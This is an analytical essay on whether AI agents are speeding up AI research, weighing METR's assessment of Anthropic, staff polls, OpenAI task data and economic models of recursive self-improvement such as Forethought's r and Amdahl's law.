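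According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR thought a large speedup unlikely because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. Its conclusion is somewhat more convincing because the data changed the team's minds rather than confirming their predictions, although readers can't see most of that data.

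### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that, according to The Indian Express.

These numbers deserve very little weight. Staff voted in the polls with emoji reactions, and METR treats the answers as very loose evidence. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey's sample size, framing and question wording. Redwood Research made similar criticisms of a fourfold gain that Anthropic reported in April in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and asked for the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. In METR's first trial, developers believed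 that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

Even if the twelvefold gain is accurately measured, it would not make the models improve twelve times as fast, because researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and ten days to run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the experiment takes just over ten days instead of twelve. The researcher can use the time saved to prepare more experiments, but each one needs computing power, and many will produce nothing useful.

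Running more experiments can still be a benefit. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Coding agents could plausibly speed up AI research this way without much long-term memory, because the researcher comes up with the idea and the agent can write the code for it in one session.

### More code and more research led by Claude

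Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Tom's Hardware notes that these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

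Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the figure still implies a large research speedup. Kwa (2026) applies several standard economic models, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. In all of them, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. In one common type, for example, eight times as much code doubles output if coding accounts for a third of the research, because the cube root of eight is two.

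The assumption about code quality is the weak point, because agents may write longer code than people would for the same job. The maintainers in METR's merge study rejected some changes partly for being too long. If half of the eightfold increase were padding, the same example would give a gain of about 1.6 times instead of 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. His result is also about a researcher's output, not how fast the models improve, so it does not independently confirm METR's estimate.

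Code counts also do not measure who decides what to build. Anthropic tries to measure this with the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. It said in September that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings, so the share would be too high if they overrate work like their own.

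According to thezvi, the writer Benjamin Todd extended this trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But a company is likely to automate the easiest work first, so the last quarter of research may be much harder to automate than the first, particularly if it includes deciding what to work on.

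METR's findings are also a reason to read the word "leads" cautiously. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, although there were signs that its independent contributions would soon matter more. METR found no highly significant contribution that AI had made entirely by itself to the most important stages of training. The quarter of the work that Claude leads may therefore not be the most important quarter.

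Self-reported figures can also be too low. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this than before, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains, according to Benzinga (2026). The private version of the same report was less definite. Brinsa says it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a speedup of more than twofold plausible.

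According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's risk report and said that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

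Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. Rapid progress appeals to investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared. But admitting that it had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy could harm the company.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often agents finish research tasks without a person stepping in, which is closer to what the take-off claim requires. Its figures for November 2026, also self-reported, show large gains since March.

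| Length of task | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still fail or need help with most of these tasks, even though none takes longer than a working day. OpenAI's stated goal for March 2028 is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

The figures also hint that agents don't get worse as a task goes on. Ord's half-life model assumes a constant risk of failure. If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, the model predicts that agents that complete 46% of the shorter tasks will complete 21% of the longer ones (0.46 squared). OpenAI reports 35%. For March, the model predicts 5%, and OpenAI reports 13%.

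Success therefore falls more slowly with length than it would if the risk of failure were constant. The gap also narrowed between March and November, when the success rate on the longer tasks rose from 57% to 76% of the rate on the shorter ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that agents lose track of the task as they work. But as with METR's time horizons, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also explain the pattern, and the longer tasks may be of a different kind.

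OpenAI's November figures weaken one sceptical argument, because both success rates at least doubled in about eight months. In September 2026, Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. That reading is out of date if the November figures cover similar work. However, a doubling in agents' success rate doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is going twice as fast, because people may still spend much of their time choosing the tasks and checking the results.

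### Work that the original authors rejected

Results were much less favourable in an experiment with outside judges. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

This suggests that programming was not the agents' main weakness. An agent can write code that runs perfectly for an experiment that doesn't answer the question, or draw a conclusion that its results don't support. Automated tests catch few of these mistakes, and a high score on well-specified tasks is a poor measure of how often an agent makes them.

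Two cases are very few, though, and the judges were not neutral. The authors had already chosen their own way to answer each question and may have judged a different approach too harshly. A comparison with human work matters because, in METR's merge study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their projects had in fact merged. The rejections would be much stronger evidence if other researchers had answered the same two questions and the authors had judged their results without knowing who wrote them.

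The authors had presumably also spent months on their questions and learned which approaches fail. An agent given only the question has none of that experience, so what looks like poor judgement could be partly a lack of context.

### Where context might matter

METR looked for bottlenecks that could stop Anthropic's models from improving further in the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant limit in algorithmic progress, computing power for training or experiments, or data. Its view changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in the result. Anthropic also removed the underlying analysis. thezvi says that there are no clear bottlenecks and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's finding is weak support for that forecast, because METR could have missed a bottleneck in eleven weeks.

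METR's list doesn't include context length or memory. METR may have thought they didn't matter, or it may have counted them as algorithmic progress, since a better way for models to remember would be a new algorithm. The published evidence doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how often agents in these companies fail because they lack information, lose track of earlier work, choose a poor experiment or make careless mistakes.

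The speedup itself is more relevant to the take-off claim. If METR is right, AI roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic despite context limits and the lack of lasting memory. A substantial speedup therefore did not require lifting those limits, which fits Kokotajlo's view that AI systems will accelerate research before anyone solves continual learning.

But most of this help came from agents working alongside researchers, who make up for much of what the agents can't remember. A researcher who knows that a similar idea failed in June, and why, can mention it when she gives the agent its next task. An agent running the whole project would have to realise that it should look for that information, then find it in its own notes. So context limits could hold back AI that runs research by itself even if they matter little for AI used as an assistant.

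## Economic models of rapid self-improvement

An AI that could do research by itself would produce better AI, which would then do the next round of research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this need not lead to the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Each improvement may also leave harder problems for the next round, so progress accelerates only if the AI gets better faster than the problems get harder.

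### Better researchers and harder ideas

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a toy example to show how these two effects compete. A company has a fixed number of chips and one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling takes six papers because the easy ideas are gone, and the two researchers need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

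If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third 4.5, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first eight months. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but nobody knows how far away they are.

Forethought captures the difference in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles:

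software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research)^r

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers also doubles each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. Doublings get faster if r is above 1, take the same time if r is exactly 1, and get slower if r is below 1.

If software efficiency first doubles in a month and r is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is instead 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

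The pace of software progress would also jump at the start, and r would determine only whether it then rises or falls. Forethought estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If those copies could replace human researchers, software efficiency might double every month or two, compared with about every six months when Forethought wrote.

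### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast cumulative human research has grown. For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and cumulative research doubles every 12.6 months, r is 1.4.

That is also Epoch AI's central estimate for computer vision, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought gives most weight to computer vision, the field closest to leading AI systems, and reports that Epoch's preliminary analysis of language models pointed to a value at least as high. Forethought concludes that r is probably above 1.

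To estimate r, Epoch measured research by the number of researchers in a field, but those researchers also had more computing power every year. Some of the progress credited to them probably came from the extra computing power, so r would probably have been lower if only the number of researchers had grown.

Cunningham and colleagues count computing power for experiments as part of research effort. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. The calculation is rough because companies don't publish how they divide their spending between staff and chips. Other factors point to a higher r. For example, Epoch's computer vision estimate covers only the cost of reaching a fixed standard, but better software also lets AI do new things. So r could well be above or below 1.

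### Work that agents can't take over

All of this assumes that AI does the whole of the research. Context limits could prevent that by leaving some of the work to people, such as remembering why a similar idea failed in June. In a model, this is labour that AI doesn't speed up, and its effect follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

The overall speed-up is 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k), where s is the share of the work that stays at its old speed and k is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose 30% of research labour depends on context that agents lack, and AI does the rest ten times faster. The speed-up is then 1 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7. If agents had the missing context and could do everything ten times faster, the speed-up would be 10.

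Research also needs computing power for experiments. If computing power is fixed, ten times as much labour brings less than ten times as much progress. A common assumption is that progress then grows with the square root of labour. Under that assumption, lifting the context limit would roughly double the pace of progress, from 1.6 to 3.2 times the old pace.

The table shows how the result depends on the share of labour that needs missing context. The figures for progress use the square root.

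| Share that needs missing context | Labour, rest 10 times faster | Progress | Labour, rest 100 times faster | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| None | 10 | 3.2 | 100 | 10 |

The context limit matters more as agents get better at everything else. If agents can't do 30% of the work, going from 10 to 100 times faster on the rest cuts the total time by only about 17%, because people's share already takes up 81% of the time when agents are 10 times faster. The limit may be a nuisance today, but it could become the main obstacle within a few generations of models.

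*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* takes its title from this problem. Its author considered AI 2027 the best-researched argument that very advanced AI will arrive soon, but expected such AI to take substantially longer.

Nobody has measured the 30% in this example, and the true share could be much smaller. Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but researchers can change how they work. If nobody remembers the result of an experiment that takes little compute, an agent can run it again. The context limit then slows research less, provided there are enough chips for the repeats.

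### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before implies a much larger speedup for its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts it at roughly tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic removed. Her calculation has three steps:

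1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. METR found that training compute had not grown faster than before, so better software must account for the acceleration. If software and computing power each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, going from two units to four takes three units from software. Cotra estimates that software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
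2. Software progress itself depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift is about tenfold.

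She stresses that a tenfold uplift is more like giving each researcher ten days of working time per calendar day than giving each one a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way.

The steps are reasonable, but they magnify any error in the starting figure. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times. If software and computing power contribute equally, the first two steps turn 1.3 into a labour uplift of 2.6, and 3 into 25. Cotra notes that her result agrees well with the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But it would be easy to find a survey that matched a result anywhere in so wide a range, and METR gives those polls very little weight.

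If the uplift really is tenfold, context limits can't be holding back much of the labour at Anthropic. By Amdahl's law, work that AI doesn't speed up at all could make up at most 10% of the total. If it made up 30%, the uplift could never exceed 3.3-fold, however fast the agents were. Only a small part of the work could still be slow because people have to supply missing context.

Cotra then argues that the acceleration may compound, as better models further speed up researchers, who then produce still better models sooner. On a naive extrapolation, this leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on the feedback staying strong as ideas get harder to find and chips get scarcer, and a doubling over one year does not establish that it will.

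### Not enough chips for experiments

The square root in Cotra's second step is a guess about how well labour can replace computing power. It allows unlimited progress, since a hundred times as much labour always brings ten times as much progress. On a stricter view, each new idea needs a certain amount of experimentation, so adding researchers doesn't help once the chips are fully occupied. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with only 10% going to final training runs.

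In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine how far labour and computing power can replace each other, using changes in their relative prices. They reasoned that when chips get cheaper compared with salaries, a company that can easily replace one with the other will shift its spending towards chips, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions will keep buying them together. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

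Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how large an experiment has to be to be useful. If researchers can test ideas on small models, better software lets them run more tests on the same chips, which is Forethought's main reply to the bottleneck argument. But if they can only test ideas in runs close to the size of the final one, experiments grow along with the models, and a company can still run only a few.

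A related worry is that some algorithms help only at large scale. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that pattern is inherent, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of improvements they could use. But it may also reflect researchers' priorities, because companies that expected ever larger training runs had good reason to develop methods suited to them.

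The November evidence weakens the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that more labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing power, and that this rules out strong bottleneck views held by some economists. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report and takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, still thinks it plausible that a shortage of computing power will limit progress a little later. He says he always found this version of the argument the most convincing.

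AI researchers also need chips to run on. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share started at 0.1%, it reached 10%, which still leaves most of the compute for other work. Another tenfold increase would leave none for experiments.

### Waiting for the next model

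Even a strong feedback loop is slow if each round takes a long time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with three quantities: how much a better model raises research productivity, how quickly further improvements get harder, and how long an improvement takes to result in better research, including the time to train, test and deploy the new model.

Suppose each new model makes research 50% faster. If a new model arrives every six months, research is 2.25 times as fast after a year. If one arrives every two months, research is more than 11 times as fast, because there are six improvements in the year instead of two.

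Forethought expects more efficient training to shorten each round of self-improvement. Some improvements, such as a better harness or a more efficient way of running the current model, need no new training run and can help researchers within days. But the largest gains have often come from new models, and a company can use the savings from efficient training to train a bigger model instead of finishing sooner.

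Training agents on longer tasks is one of the main proposals for giving them the context they lack. It could increase the gain from each round of self-improvement, but it could also reduce the number of rounds in a year because each attempt takes longer.

### Learning from use in the real world

AI systems may lack some experience that they can get only outside the laboratory. A company can check automatically whether a training program runs faster, but not whether an agent would handle a hospital's purchasing well. If progress depends on this experience, it is limited by how quickly customers adopt the products and report what went wrong.

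A company could try to avoid the problem by putting research first. *a distillation of ajeya cotra and arvind narayanan* describes Cotra's worry that AI companies might earn just enough to keep going and direct most of their effort towards speeding up AI and hardware research. They would not build a great personal assistant now if a burst of rapid progress would make it much easier to build later.

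Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, is more sceptical. He takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but argued in his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In the discussion with Cotra, he said he would see it as really strong evidence, and change much of his thinking, if AI companies were quickly letting their own systems act as team leaders, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

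Cunningham and colleagues show how both could be right. They distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Self-improvement needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at mathematics, code optimisation and other work that computers can check, while progress in less orderly jobs stayed slow.

OpenAI's recent data on its own research work partly fit this picture. Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. AI research is itself partly one of those less orderly jobs, so the slow spread to real work could hold back self-improvement as well as AI's effects on everyone else.

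A company that neglected its products to put research first could also fall behind in computing power, unless investors were willing to wait. Products bring in revenue or attract investment, and that money buys the chips that research needs.

### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress would now accelerate without more staff or computing power. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, that gain has to roughly double research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

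They then estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is well below 15%. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by a smaller proportion, so the true figure could be much lower than 9%.

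The threshold is just as uncertain. The 15% assumes that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates, including one of tenfold a year that counts improvements at every stage of training. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9%. The judgement that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which published estimate is used. Still, the 9% relies on a generous survey figure, so the judgement seems more likely right than wrong for the period it covers.

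This calculation predates METR's assessment. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour uplift changes the result less than its size suggests, because under her own assumption about computing power, ten times the labour is only about 3.2 times the research effort. Over 16 points, that averages 7.5% a point. Anthropic's latest internal models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the average further.

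However, an average can hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point on the index to be more useful than the one before, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Staff at Anthropic reported twice as large a gain in October as they had a few months earlier. If the index rose by less than 4.5 points between the two polls, labour would have passed the 15% mark, but total research effort would have passed it only if the rise was less than about 2.3 points. The polls are far too weak to show whether either did.

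A loop below the threshold would also produce the doubled pace. Suppose growth in staff and computing power brings a certain amount of software progress each year, and each gain leads to a further gain half its size through better AI researchers. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2. Software progress settles at twice its old pace and stays there as long as staff and computing power keep growing at the same rate. At or above the threshold, each gain leads to another at least as large, so the sum has no limit and the pace keeps rising.

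These two cases can look alike after one year. Later, the pace would level off in one and keep rising in the other without faster growth in staff and chips.

Davidson similarly distinguishes between AI taking over AI research and an intelligence explosion following. He now strongly expects the takeover to happen sooner than he had thought, because better models have increased research labour much more than he expected. He has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that an explosion would follow, because he has changed his mind only slightly about how much that labour can achieve without more computing power.

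He also argues, against sceptics, that if AI labour did not cause much of the recent acceleration, then something else made progress easier, such as better reinforcement learning. Each unit of research effort is then worth more than people thought, which would also make a future feedback loop stronger. This holds only if the easier progress lasts, and the gain from a new training method may be a one-off.

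The November evidence makes it more likely that the loop is close to the threshold, but does not show that the loop has crossed it. The evidence that Anthropic removed might show whether it has, since METR found that evidence more informative than the index.

### What lifting context limits would change

Amdahl's law and r together show when agents with enough context would bring lasting acceleration rather than a single jump. In the earlier case, AI does its part of the research ten times faster. If each doubling of software efficiency also doubles that speed, acceleration lasts only if doubling the AI's speed raises the pace of research by more than the next doubling of software requires. The table gives the value of r at which this happens. "Ample" means a shortage of chips doesn't hold back research, and "fixed" means progress grows with the square root of labour.

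| Labour that AI can't speed up | Computing power | Pace of research, AI 10 times faster | Pace, AI 20 times faster | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | ample | 2.7 | 3.0 | 7 |
| 30% | fixed | 1.6 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 10% | ample | 5.3 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| 10% | fixed | 2.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| None | ample | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| None | fixed | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2 |

If AI can't do 30% of the labour, acceleration can't sustain itself at any value of r in Epoch's range for computer vision. Once AI can do all of it, Epoch's central estimate of 1.4 is high enough to sustain acceleration if computing power is ample, but not if it is fixed. With fixed computing power, lifting the context limit would double the pace of research from 1.6 to 3.2 times the original. It wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, because each later doubling of software would take longer than the last unless the company added chips or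 staff.

The rows for 10% show what would happen if the parity claim were only nearly right. Suppose agents with enough context could do 90% of research labour, while the other 10% still needed a person to judge which experiments are worth running. The pace would again roughly double if computing power was ample, but the acceleration would last only if r exceeded 2.6, which is above the top of Epoch's range. The take-off claim therefore holds only if context is very nearly the last thing that agents lack.

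Temporary bursts can also come from the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a computation with two necessary stages, only one of which AI is good at improving. If both stages start out using the same amount of compute, reducing one to zero halves the total, and then progress stops until something improves the other. They call this a growth spurt, and a company in the middle of one might easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

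The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps the share of human work fixed while AI improves. Better models will probably take over some of that share. Suppose it halves from 30% to 15% as the AI's speed doubles from 10 to 20. With ample computing power, the pace rises from 2.7 to 5.2 times the original. It nearly doubles, as it would if AI did all the work, and an r of just over 1 is enough for acceleration. Progress could then accelerate despite context limits, for as long as each generation of models kept reducing the share of work left to people.

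AI systems that do research might also remove the limit. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a system with only narrow abilities could discover a way for models to learn efficiently from few examples and update their weights while in use. Kokotajlo expects this route. But finding such a method may require the kind of long, poorly specified research that agents do worst at.
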